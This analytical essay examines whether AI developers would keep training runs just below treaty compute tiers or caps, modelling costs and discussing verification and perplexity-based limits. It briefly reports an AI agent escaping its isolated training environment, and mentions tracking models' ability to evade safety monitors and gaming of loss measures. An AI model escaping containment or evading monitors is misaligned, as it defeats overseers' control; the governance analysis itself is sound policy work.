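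A few developers have said publicly that one of their models is below a compute threshold. In February 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate that the model took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The remark doesn't look like an attempt to avoid a legal duty, because President Trump had revoked the reporting order a month earlier and the model was probably above the EU's lower threshold.

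Meta reported that its video model Movie Gen took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. This is the closest public example of a model just under a legal threshold, but a single model may fall there by chance. Kumar and Manning note that it's unclear whether the EU would treat video models as general-purpose AI.

If a cluster did appear, budgets would be one of the other explanations to rule out. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate. At that price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $98 million, so a company with a $100 million training budget would end up very close to the American threshold without thinking about the law.

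The number of chips a developer owns could also put its training runs just below a threshold. Training on 3,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% of their full speed, takes 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 8% below the EU threshold of 10^25. With 30,000 chips, the total is 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 8% below the US threshold of 10^26. Companies tend to buy chips in round numbers, and the original GPT-4 trained for 90 to 100 days, so runs of about these sizes are likely to be common.

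Limited chip supply could also keep a group of developers' training runs near the same size. Epoch AI's list has estimates for four Chinese models, all between 1.1 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while its estimate for the largest American model is 4.6 × 10^26. American export controls may explain some of that difference. Many developers also spent 2023 and 2024 trying to match GPT-4, which would put their models near 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

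Inflection announced in November 2023 that training Inflection-2 had taken about 10^25 FLOP, shortly before EU negotiators agreed on that number as a threshold in December. Someone who saw only a list of models and their training compute might mistake the figure for a reaction to the law.

Official records would be much better than these estimates, but the EU's will be less complete for models below its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold. The list could therefore reveal a shortage of models just above the threshold but not a surplus just below it. Most developers of smaller general-purpose models must still record the compute they used and give that record to the Commission's AI Office on request, though those who release their models openly may be exempt.

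## Whether developers would keep runs below a declaration tier

Public data can't yet show whether developers avoid compute thresholds, but we can estimate when avoiding one would benefit them. Developers choose training compute in advance and can change it easily. For example, ending a 90-day run nine days early cuts its compute by 10%.

Let T be the declaration tier, X the compute a developer would use if there were no tier, and f the cost of declaring as a share of the run's planned budget. In the square-root model used earlier, stopping at T loses (1 − √(T/X))² of that budget. Stopping pays whenever this loss is smaller than f, which is the same as

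X < T / (1 − √f)²

The last column of this table assumes that developers plan 40 runs in every tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale:

| Cost of declaring, share of planned budget | Largest run cut to fit | Size of that cut | Runs moved below the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.11 times the tier | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 1.23 times the tier | 19% | 3.7 |
| 4% | 1.56 times the tier | 36% | 7.8 |

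These figures are illustrative because nobody knows f or the spacing of planned runs. At a cost of 1%, fewer than four runs move below the tier, and the other 36 or so in the tenfold range above it go ahead at full size. If a run's value grows with the logarithm of its compute instead of the square root, the 1.23 falls to 1.16 and about 2.5 runs move.

Raising the cost of a declaration 16-fold, from 0.25% to 4%, moves only a little over four times as many runs below the tier.

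### What declaring would cost

Paperwork is probably the cheapest part. The FTC estimated that its standard merger form takes 37 hours, which comes to about $11,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. At the price Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, training costs about $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. The same $11,000 form would therefore matter a great deal at one tier and hardly at all at another:

| Tier | Cost of a run at the tier | Largest run worth cutting to avoid the form |
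|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 4.2 times the tier |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 1.07 times the tier |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 1.02 times the tier |

If the tier were as low as the 10^22 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' treaty, paperwork alone could cause a lot of bunching, mostly among university groups and small companies. An authority could reduce it with a short form for small runs. If the form took one hour, the 4.2 would fall to about 1.4.

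Delay could cost much more. A developer whose chips stood idle for a week while it waited for permission to start a 90-day run would lose almost 8% of its budget. A loss that large would make it worthwhile to cut runs planned at up to 1.9 times the tier to just below it. But a developer can usually file early or use the chips for other work while it waits, and a duty to notify, like the EU's, involves no wait.

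Developers do see lost weeks as a competitive setback. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped the isolated environment it was training in. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). However, a pause like that is much more disruptive than a filing, and Anthropic chose to delay the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks in November.

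Developers' strongest reason to stay below a declaration tier could be to avoid revealing their models' capabilities to competitors. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in November 2026 on how well the company's models predict text, he wrote that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", according to Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures, and notes in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that labs rarely share this kind of data.

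Training compute is sensitive for a similar reason. If a strong model took little compute, rivals can infer that its developer has found better methods. Along with Kaplan's article, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that one generation of Claude models needed about 50,000 H100 chips. Using only the disclosed upper limit, the commenter lowered that to about 25,000 and cut the estimated number of parameters active for each token from 650 billion to 450 billion, though the new figures were still guesses.

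A declaration to a confidential authority would reveal less than a public statement, but a leak could still be costly. If a leak would cost a developer $50 million, and declaring raised the chance of a leak by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $500,000. For a tier at 10^25 FLOP, that would make it worthwhile to shrink runs planned at up to about 1.5 times the tier to just below it, compared with 1.07 times for the paperwork alone.

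Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, developers would submit a run's code and data as well as its size. A developer could reasonably see giving its training code to inspectors from a rival state as a bigger burden than the rest of the filing. The evidence from companies is consistent with this, since they avoided disclosure mainly when competitors or auditors could use the information against them.

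OpenAI and Anthropic, however, both published figures they could have kept private, because they wanted to influence how the industry sets limits. A declaration might similarly give a developer some standing with governments, or show customers and investors that it trains at the frontier. A company that wants to look like a leader has little reason to keep its runs just below the tier.

### Who plans runs near the tier

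The formula applies only to developers whose planned runs are slightly above the tier, and leading developers often plan runs far above it. Training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes 5,000 times the compute of Scher and colleagues' 10^22 FLOP tier. Its developer would never consider shrinking the run to that tier, however much declaring it cost.

Growth also carries developers past the tier quickly. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for the largest runs, a developer's planned runs would grow from the tier to 1.23 times the tier in about seven weeks. The developer might trim one run to stay below the tier, but its next run would be well above it. Smaller developers grow more slowly, and new ones keep arriving, so some developers would always be in the range. But the same developers wouldn't stay there for a decade, as a French firm with 49 employees might.

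But Anthropic has disclosed that most of the year's Claude models, including some that pushed the frontier, were below 10^26 FLOP, far less than Epoch AI's trend implies for the largest runs. The figure includes later training as well as the first stage, according to backslashN, though a commenter in the same thread thinks Anthropic's largest models probably took more. With a higher tier at 10^25 FLOP, some frontier models could therefore be close enough to the tier for their developers to consider trimming them.

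These models all fall below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, but that is weak evidence of bunching. A developer trying only to stay under the threshold would use nearly all the compute it allowed, whereas backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less".

The square-root model also leaves out competition. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a developer that cuts a run by 19% has to wait about three and a half months to get the same result from the smaller run. In the model, that cut costs 1% of the budget, or about $120,000 for a run planned at 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP. A company racing its rivals seems very unlikely to give up three and a half months to save $120,000.

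Bunching seems most likely for models that aren't competing for the lead. These include cheaper versions of a company's main model, models for a particular industry, and models from developers well behind the leaders. Training one of these with 10% less compute makes a slightly worse product, which is close to what the square-root model assumes. Their developers may still have secrets to protect, and the cost of declaring is a larger share of a smaller budget.

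Better training methods could make these developers either more or less likely to stay below a fixed tier. A developer that only needs a model good enough for a certain job can train one with less compute every year, so it gives up less by staying below the tier. But a developer that always wants the best model it can afford may plan larger runs, because better methods make each extra FLOP more useful. In the square-root model, a method that makes compute twice as effective doubles the best size for a run.

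### Why the cluster would be broad

French employers could report exactly 49 employees, but a developer doesn't know in advance exactly how much compute a model will take. Runs fail and restart, and developers train a model further when the first results are disappointing. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the first stage of training, pre-training, accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on the later stages, whose length is harder to predict.

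If the rule requires a declaration before training starts, a developer that crosses the tier by accident has broken it. A careful developer will therefore aim lower. Suppose that final totals are almost always within about 20% of the plan, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The target then depends on how much risk the developer accepts:

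- for a 5% chance of crossing, it aims about 15% below the tier
- for a 1% chance, it aims about 21% below

Even if every developer accepted the 5% risk and chose the same target, nine out of ten final totals would be spread between 72% and 100% of the tier instead of forming a spike. In practice, developers would differ in how well they forecast and how cautious they are, which would spread the totals further.

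The margin also makes staying below the tier more expensive. A run planned at 1.23 times the tier now has to come down to 0.85, which costs 2.9% of its budget instead of 1%, so its developer will declare if declaring costs 1%. Only runs planned between 0.85 and 1.05 times the tier are worth cutting, and most of those would have ended up below the tier anyway. With 40 runs per tenfold range, the number of runs that move from above the tier to below it falls from 3.7 to less than one.

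The margin needed below the threshold depends on the rule. Under a rule like the EU's, which gives developers two weeks to notify, a developer needs hardly any, because it can plan to finish just below the threshold and notify after crossing it if the model needs more training than expected. Bunching would probably be tighter under a treaty that allowed this than under one that required approval in advance.

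### A second cluster below the compute cap

A compute cap prohibits larger runs, so developers can't exceed it by paying for a declaration. If they complied, every run they would have planned above the cap would shrink or disappear. With 40 planned runs per tenfold range of compute, a declaration tier that costs 1% moves fewer than four runs, while a cap affects all 40 in the tenfold range above it and any larger ones.

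The stakes for each run are also much higher. In the square-root model, a developer that planned twice the cap loses the equivalent of 8.6% of its planned budget by stopping there, and one that planned ten times the cap loses 47%. Many would use as much of the allowance as they could, as navies did when they built cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. Their runs would cluster further below the cap than runs would below the tier, because crossing the cap would be a serious violation. With the same forecasting errors as before, a developer that accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of crossing would aim 27% below the cap.

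The cluster at the cap should also grow over time, while the one at the tier stays about the same size. In the proposals that have both limits, the cap is 100 times the tier, so a developer whose plans grow fivefold a year would go from the tier to the cap in a little under three years. It would pass the tier in a few weeks, but it would stay below the cap for as long as the cap applied, and other developers would join it there.

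Developers near either limit might also divide their work, or count it differently, to stay below the limit, particularly because compute rules often leave some kinds of training uncounted, as Epoch AI notes. They would have much more reason to do this at the cap, where they would otherwise have to give up part of the run, than at the declaration tier, where they would only have to fill in a form.

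A cap would leave developers free to get more out of each FLOP, unless the agreement also restricted research into better methods. If they had to keep runs the same size for several years, they would build up improvements they couldn't fully use. If the cap then rose, or a developer broke the agreement, the next large run could produce a sudden jump in capability.

### Limiting what a model can do instead of its compute

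In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit of another kind, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of

−ln(probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower number is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

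Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. According to Constantin, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

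A perplexity limit would work more like a compute cap than a declaration tier, so developers would presumably keep runs just below it too. They might also reach it quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the loss of today's best model, but at the new rate they would take about four months.

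Perplexity is attractive mainly because it accounts for better methods. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that two developers can use the same compute and end up with very different models. One person quoted by Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" because so much of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient training.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with three objections. The first is that perplexity is measured after pre-training, so it doesn't capture what a model learns later from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

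| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

His second objection, the most relevant to bunching, is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, says he expects avoiding the limit this way to cost almost nothing. Stopping a training run early, by contrast, makes the model weaker. If a developer can change its measured loss at no cost, it has a reason to do so even if it barely minds the limit, and the models clustered below the limit may not have been held back at all. French employers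 were in a similar position when they reported 49 employees on tax returns that nobody checked.

Small errors in the measured loss would matter too. At the rate of progress since February 2026, overstating the loss by 0.01 would hide about three weeks of improvement, compared with more than five months at the earlier rate. Compute is harder to disguise than loss because an inspector can check the developer's count against its chips, electricity use and invoices.

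Companies can't yet compare their loss readings either. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so their loss per token is lower even if they predict text equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily solve this with a shared test set.

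They agree that companies could game the measure, and say that a limit would need either good faith or competent auditors with access to the training methods and data. They still favour a limit. They expect auditors to notice the most blatant gaming, after which the companies could improve the standard. They worry more that a perplexity limit, like a compute cap, would cause unused progress to build up.

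Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, test scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, particularly once companies can improve their models only through later training.

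Kaplan would publish loss figures but wouldn't rely on them alone. Faisal lists the three other measures he wants to track: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. He links this to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. That rule wouldn't depend on compute, but someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, and a company in a hurry would have reason to argue that its model falls just short.

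## What a cluster of runs below the tier would show

An authority that relies on declarations can't see a cluster below the tier, because developers don't declare those runs. If ten developers each trimmed a run to just under the tier, the authority would receive ten fewer declarations. Researchers could measure bunching among mergers because many unreported deals still become public. For training runs, an authority would need other records that cover runs of every size.

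### Where undeclared runs leave a trace

Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, developers can train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight. But the draft also puts duties on chip owners. Each country must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, list the type and number of chips, and update the register every 90 days.

A chip register can be used to estimate the most training a country could have done, but not how developers divided that training into runs. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, which is enough for one run of that size or about 300 runs just below the tier.

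The draft also allows the treaty's technical body to make operators of registered clusters declare what their chips are doing, and to check the declarations by repeating some of the work. This would reveal runs below the tier, because the duty to declare depends on the size of the cluster, not the run.

The register does not cover clusters of up to 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 16 would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, two years to reach 10^24 and 20 years to reach 10^25. A university group could therefore train just below a tier of 10^22 on unregistered chips, but almost any run near a tier of 10^25 would need a registered cluster or a hidden one.

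*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) treats undeclared work on known clusters and the existence of unknown clusters as separate problems, which inspectors can investigate at the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that progress in distributed training may let developers combine small clusters for a large run, so a cluster that looks too small to matter may be part of one.

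Data-centre records can help find unknown computing clusters, but only large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably pick out facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A facility with 5,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

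Lists of published models are another source, but they are weak near the threshold, where a cluster would be. A cluster just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would consist largely of models like the 22 that Epoch AI thinks are probably, but not certainly, below it. Coverage is worse at lower levels of compute. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met the criteria for its dataset of notable models.

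### How rough estimates hide a narrow cluster

Because developers can't predict their compute exactly, a realistic cluster would probably extend from about 80% of the tier up to the tier itself. Outsiders' compute estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, so their estimates for these runs would range from less than half the tier to more than double it.

Remote measurements can be more accurate than that. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom combined two kinds of seismic wave to estimate the size of a Soviet nuclear test in September 1988. Their estimate of 113 kilotons was very close to experts' measurements at the site, but the method's typical error was still a factor of 1.28.

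The table below supposes that the tier increases the number of runs in the 20% band by 40%, the excess found among mergers. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and uses the earlier rule that an excess e needs 4/e² expected cases to reach two standard errors:

| Accuracy of the compute figures | Extra runs that still appear in the band | Apparent excess | Expected runs needed in the band |
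|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of 5%, from inspected records | 82% | 33% | 37 |
| Typical error of a factor of 1.28, as in the 1988 estimate | 34% | 14% | 220 |
| Wrong by a factor of 2 on average | 10% | 4% | 2,400 |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because the shortage of runs just above the tier would also spread into the band and cancel some of the excess. No tier is likely to have 2,400 runs just below it, except perhaps a very low one. An authority that wants to detect a cluster therefore needs developers' or operators' own records, and a way to check them.

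### Estimating the cost of declaring

Declarations show how many runs fall just above the tier. If there are none, the authority can estimate how much developers dislike declaring, even though it can't see where the missing runs went.

In the square-root model, the largest run X that developers cut to the tier T is the one for which the loss equals the cost of declaring. As a share of planned spending, that cost is therefore

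f = (1 − √(T/X))²

If there are no runs between the tier and 1.5 times the tier, f is (1 − √(1/1.5))², or about 3.4%. At a tier of 10^25 FLOP, where a run costs about $10 million, the developer at the edge of the gap planned to spend $15 million and would give up about 3.4% of that, or $500,000, to avoid declaring. An $11,000 form can't explain a loss that large, so the authority would do better to look at delays or developers' fear of leaks than to shorten the form.

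The 3.4% estimate depends on several assumptions, and most plausible changes to them raise it. If a run's value grows with the logarithm of its compute, the same gap implies 7.2%. If developers aim 15% below the tier to avoid crossing it by accident, the square-root model gives 6.1%. Competition would also raise the estimate, since a developer in a race loses more by training a smaller model than either formula accounts for.

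Chance alone can leave a gap just above the tier when there are few runs. With ten planned runs in every tenfold range of compute, the stretch between the tier and 1.5 times the tier would be empty about one time in six, even if declaring were no burden. With 40, about seven runs would fall there on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000. Developers also tend to scale up in large steps when they buy new chips, which can leave gaps unrelated to the law.

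A completely empty stretch just above the tier would be surprising, because developers differ in how much they mind declaring a run. The number of runs would more likely rise gradually with distance above the tier. The authority could then estimate how much different developers mind declaring, but only by assuming how many runs there would be without the tier.

### Smaller runs or smaller numbers

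A cluster just below the tier in developers' own records could mean that developers used less compute to stay under it, or that they recorded false figures. The French researchers could tell the two apart because a second record counted the same workers. An inspector with a second measure of compute could do the same for training runs.

If developers trained smaller models, both measures would put the runs below the tier. If they understated their compute, the second measure would put some of those runs above it. The understatements should also be just large enough to bring each run under the tier, so the compute of a run at 1.3 times the tier would be understated by about a quarter. Careless counting would produce errors in both directions, about as often far from the tier as near it.

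Splitting is harder to detect because both measures could agree about every part. Inspectors would have to look for a run that starts from another run's model. The draft treaty defines further training of a finished model as a separate run, so a developer could argue that two consecutive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP were both below the tier, even though the resulting model took 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP in total.

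The second measure has to be accurate. Chip logs alone aren't, because runs reach different fractions of the chips' full speed. At the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical, 3,000 H100s could perform between 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the same logs could come from a run below or above a 10^25 tier.

Electricity bills also give only a rough estimate of a run's compute. By Epoch AI's formula for power draw, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling. A run of 10^25 FLOP then uses between 7.7 and 12.9 gigawatt-hours, depending on how fast the chips worked. A bill could therefore expose a developer that declared half its real compute, but not one that declared 10% too little.

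An inspector can get a more precise count by repeating part of the training. The inspector retrains a short stretch of the run with the same code and data, checks that the result matches, counts the operations, and scales that count up to the full run. This catches a false count, but only if the developer has kept its code, data and intermediate versions of the model. It has no obligation to keep them for a run below the tier unless the treaty requires it.

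A second measure can be wrong for everyone at once, as the Soviet nuclear tests show. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80 kilotons. Analysts using a formula derived mostly from Nevada tests estimated 300 kilotons. The treaty required both countries to share data on two tests from each test area so that analysts could correct for local rock, but they did so only in 1988, over 12 years after the limit took effect. Inspectors of AI training could avoid this kind of error by measuring a few runs of known size on each type of chip before comparing anyone's records.

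### Evidence against one developer

Suppose an authority establishes that there are 40% more runs just below the tier than there would be without it. For every 100 runs that would have been there anyway, there are 40 because of the rule. The share of runs in the band that are there because of the rule is therefore

0.4 / 1.4 ≈ 29%

So if an inspector picks one run from the band and knows nothing else about it, there is a 71% chance that the tier did not affect its size. With an excess of 10%, that chance would be 91%. Even if the tier doubled the number of runs in the band, it would be 50%.

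A run that is in the band because of the rule is still lawful if the developer really made it smaller. If a quarter of the developers who avoided the tier had falsified their compute figures, about 7% of the runs in the band would involve a violation, so an authority that accused every developer in the band would be wrong about 93% of the time.

Other evidence could raise the probability that a developer avoided the tier from 29% to 95%, but it would have to be nearly 50 times as likely if the developer had avoided the tier as if it hadn't. An internal message asking engineers to keep a run under the tier might be that strong. American prosecutors need similar evidence of intent when a customer splits cash deposits. A company's refusal to discuss its training methods isn't strong enough, because most companies refuse.

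A developer with many runs in the band is more suspicious than a developer with one. Suppose about 10% of runs near the tier would fall in the band by chance. If a developer carries out five such runs and they are independent, the chance that at least four fall in the band is about 1 in 2,200. But if the authority checks 200 developers with five such runs each, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of them will have such a record by luck. A developer's runs may also not be independent. A company that uses the same chips for the same 90 days every time will get about the same compute every time, even if it isn't trying to stay below the tier.

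Nuclear verification offers a precedent for reading many cases together. A few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons after analysts applied the best correction for geology, according to van der Vink and Paine. All of them were within the scatter expected from measurement error if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less. Treating the highest estimate as a violation would have ignored that scatter.

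A false accusation could do far more damage under an AI treaty than under a tax law. Scher and colleagues' draft assumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It allows countries to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A 29% chance that a developer avoided paperwork shouldn't influence such a decision.

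### Danger on either side of the tier

The tier marks the point where checking seems worthwhile, not the point where models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose cautious thresholds because, they write, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler also point to uncertainty about what models below the frontier can do.

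A model trained with 10% less compute than the tier is nearly as capable as a model trained at the tier. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, better methods make up for a 10% cut in about five weeks. Differences between developers matter more. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model trained with almost twice its compute.

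A fixed tier also becomes a worse guide to a model's capability over time. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, in about four years a run just below 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained today at the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. This is a main reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better training methods.

A cluster would show that the authority was missing information it had expected to get. It wouldn't by itself show whether the models in it were dangerous or safe. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would study models trained above the tier to track how much capability developers get from each FLOP. If 40 runs were planned per tenfold range of compute, and every run planned at up to 1.5 times the tier moved below it, the body would lose about 7 of the 40.

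Those seven might not be typical either. Mergers were most likely to be just below the notification threshold when the authorities had most reason to object. Similarly, the draft treaty allows only approved training methods above the tier, so a developer that wants to try an unapproved method has a strong reason to stay under it. The authority could therefore miss the experiments that matter most for tracking progress. Some of them might break the separate restrictions on research, but the size of a run doesn't reveal its methods.

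### If no cluster appears

An authority that finds no cluster can't conclude that developers are willing to declare, because there may be too few runs to show one. With 40 planned runs per tenfold range, only about four would fall within 20% below the tier. The count would have to reach eight to stand out from chance at the usual one-in-20 level. Even if the tier raised the expected count by 40%, the actual count would reach eight less than one time in five.

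Detecting bunching gets easier only slowly as the number of models grows. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If 306 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^28 FLOP, about ten would fall in a 20% band. That is too few to detect a 40% excess reliably, even with exact compute figures. An authority could combine several years of records, but the developers, chips and training methods would change over those years.

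Other explanations leave different traces:

| Why no cluster appears | What the authority could look for |
|---|---|
| Declaring is cheap | About as many runs just above the tier as just below it |
| Runs are too few to tell | Small counts on both sides, and a margin of error that includes a large excess |
| Developers leave wide safety margins | A shortage just above the tier, with the extra runs spread thinly far below it |
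| Developers hide runs | Chips missing from registers, or clusters that use more electricity than their declared work explains |

Hidden runs are the most worrying possibility and the hardest to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors who can't find hidden facilities monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". They think a country that actively concealed a site could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the larger number would be difficult. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A developer with access to such a site doesn't need to trim its declared runs to stay below the tier, so a smooth distribution of declared runs is consistent with both honest reporting and large-scale cheating.

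The records still have some use. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that every monitoring network has a size below which it can't detect nuclear tests with confidence. A treaty can still be worthwhile if its benefits outweigh the possible harm from undetected violations. For AI, that comparison depends on how much a hidden run could achieve, and it becomes less favorable as developers need less compute for the same result.

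### What a treaty body could do

A cluster is a better reason to examine the rule than to accuse the developers in it. An authority could do three useful things without deciding that anyone has done wrong.

Inspectors could check a random sample of the runs recorded just below the tier. Suppose 100 runs a year are recorded there, and seven of them are really above the tier. If inspectors pick 20 at random and measure their compute properly, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one false figure. Because selection is random, no developer has to defend itself just because its run is a suspicious size. But this method only works if operators keep a list of their runs, and it can't find unlisted runs.

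If a cluster of runs just below the tier were concentrated in one country, another country could reasonably raise a concern under the draft treaty. The first country would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The cluster would be a weak basis for a challenge inspection, which requires credible information about dangerous activities. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must agree to each inspection, so either could apparently block one on its own territory. The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in any country, too few for routine sampling.

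If developers are splitting training into smaller runs to stay below the tier, the authority could add up all the training that went into a model, as the FTC adds together a buyer's purchases of shares. If fear of leaks explains the cluster, the authority could ask for less information at the tier and require code and data only for larger runs. It could also move the tier and see whether the cluster moves with it.

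Lowering the tier would cover the runs in the existing cluster, but developers could form a new cluster below the new line. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if inaction poses a security risk. A cluster of lawful runs would rarely justify such a change, and either the United States or China can veto any other change.

The main objection to checking runs just below the tier is that it penalises lawful conduct. Under the draft, runs below the tier need no oversight, so a developer that trained a smaller model to avoid declaring it did what the rule allowed. If inspectors checked every run above 80% of the tier, the tier would in effect move to 80%, and developers would have reason to stay just below that. Most of the developers they checked would also have chosen runs of that size if there had been no tier.

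Random checks whose probability rises gradually with a run's size would answer part of this objection. Suppose a declaration and a check each cost 1% of the budget of a run at the tier, and the chance of a check rises steadily from zero at half the tier to 100% at the tier. In that range, each extra dollar of compute then adds two cents to the expected cost of checks. In the square-root model, developers there would shrink their runs by about 4%, but they would no longer face a jump in cost at the tier.

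The treaty would have to set out these checks in advance and limit what inspectors could take from them. A developer that accepted a rule without oversight below the tier could reasonably object if the authority later added oversight in response to developers' behavior. It would have less reason to object to a check that was in the treaty from the start, imposed little burden and carried no presumption of guilt.

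There should also be a rule for small errors. The nuclear test treaties allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the 150-kiloton limit a year, in what people called the "whoops" clause. A similar allowance for declarations would let a developer report that a run had unexpectedly finished 5% above the tier without admitting to a violation. Developers who would have stayed well below the tier to avoid crossing it by accident might then leave smaller margins.

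The countries would also need to agree beforehand on how much statistical evidence justifies each step. The Office of Technology Assessment describes verification as both political and technical, because countries have to decide how much risk they will accept and which breaches matter. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty could present a cluster of lawful runs as cheating, much as opponents of a test ban exaggerated the errors in seismic estimates, according to van der Vink and Paine. An agreed threshold for evidence would make that harder.
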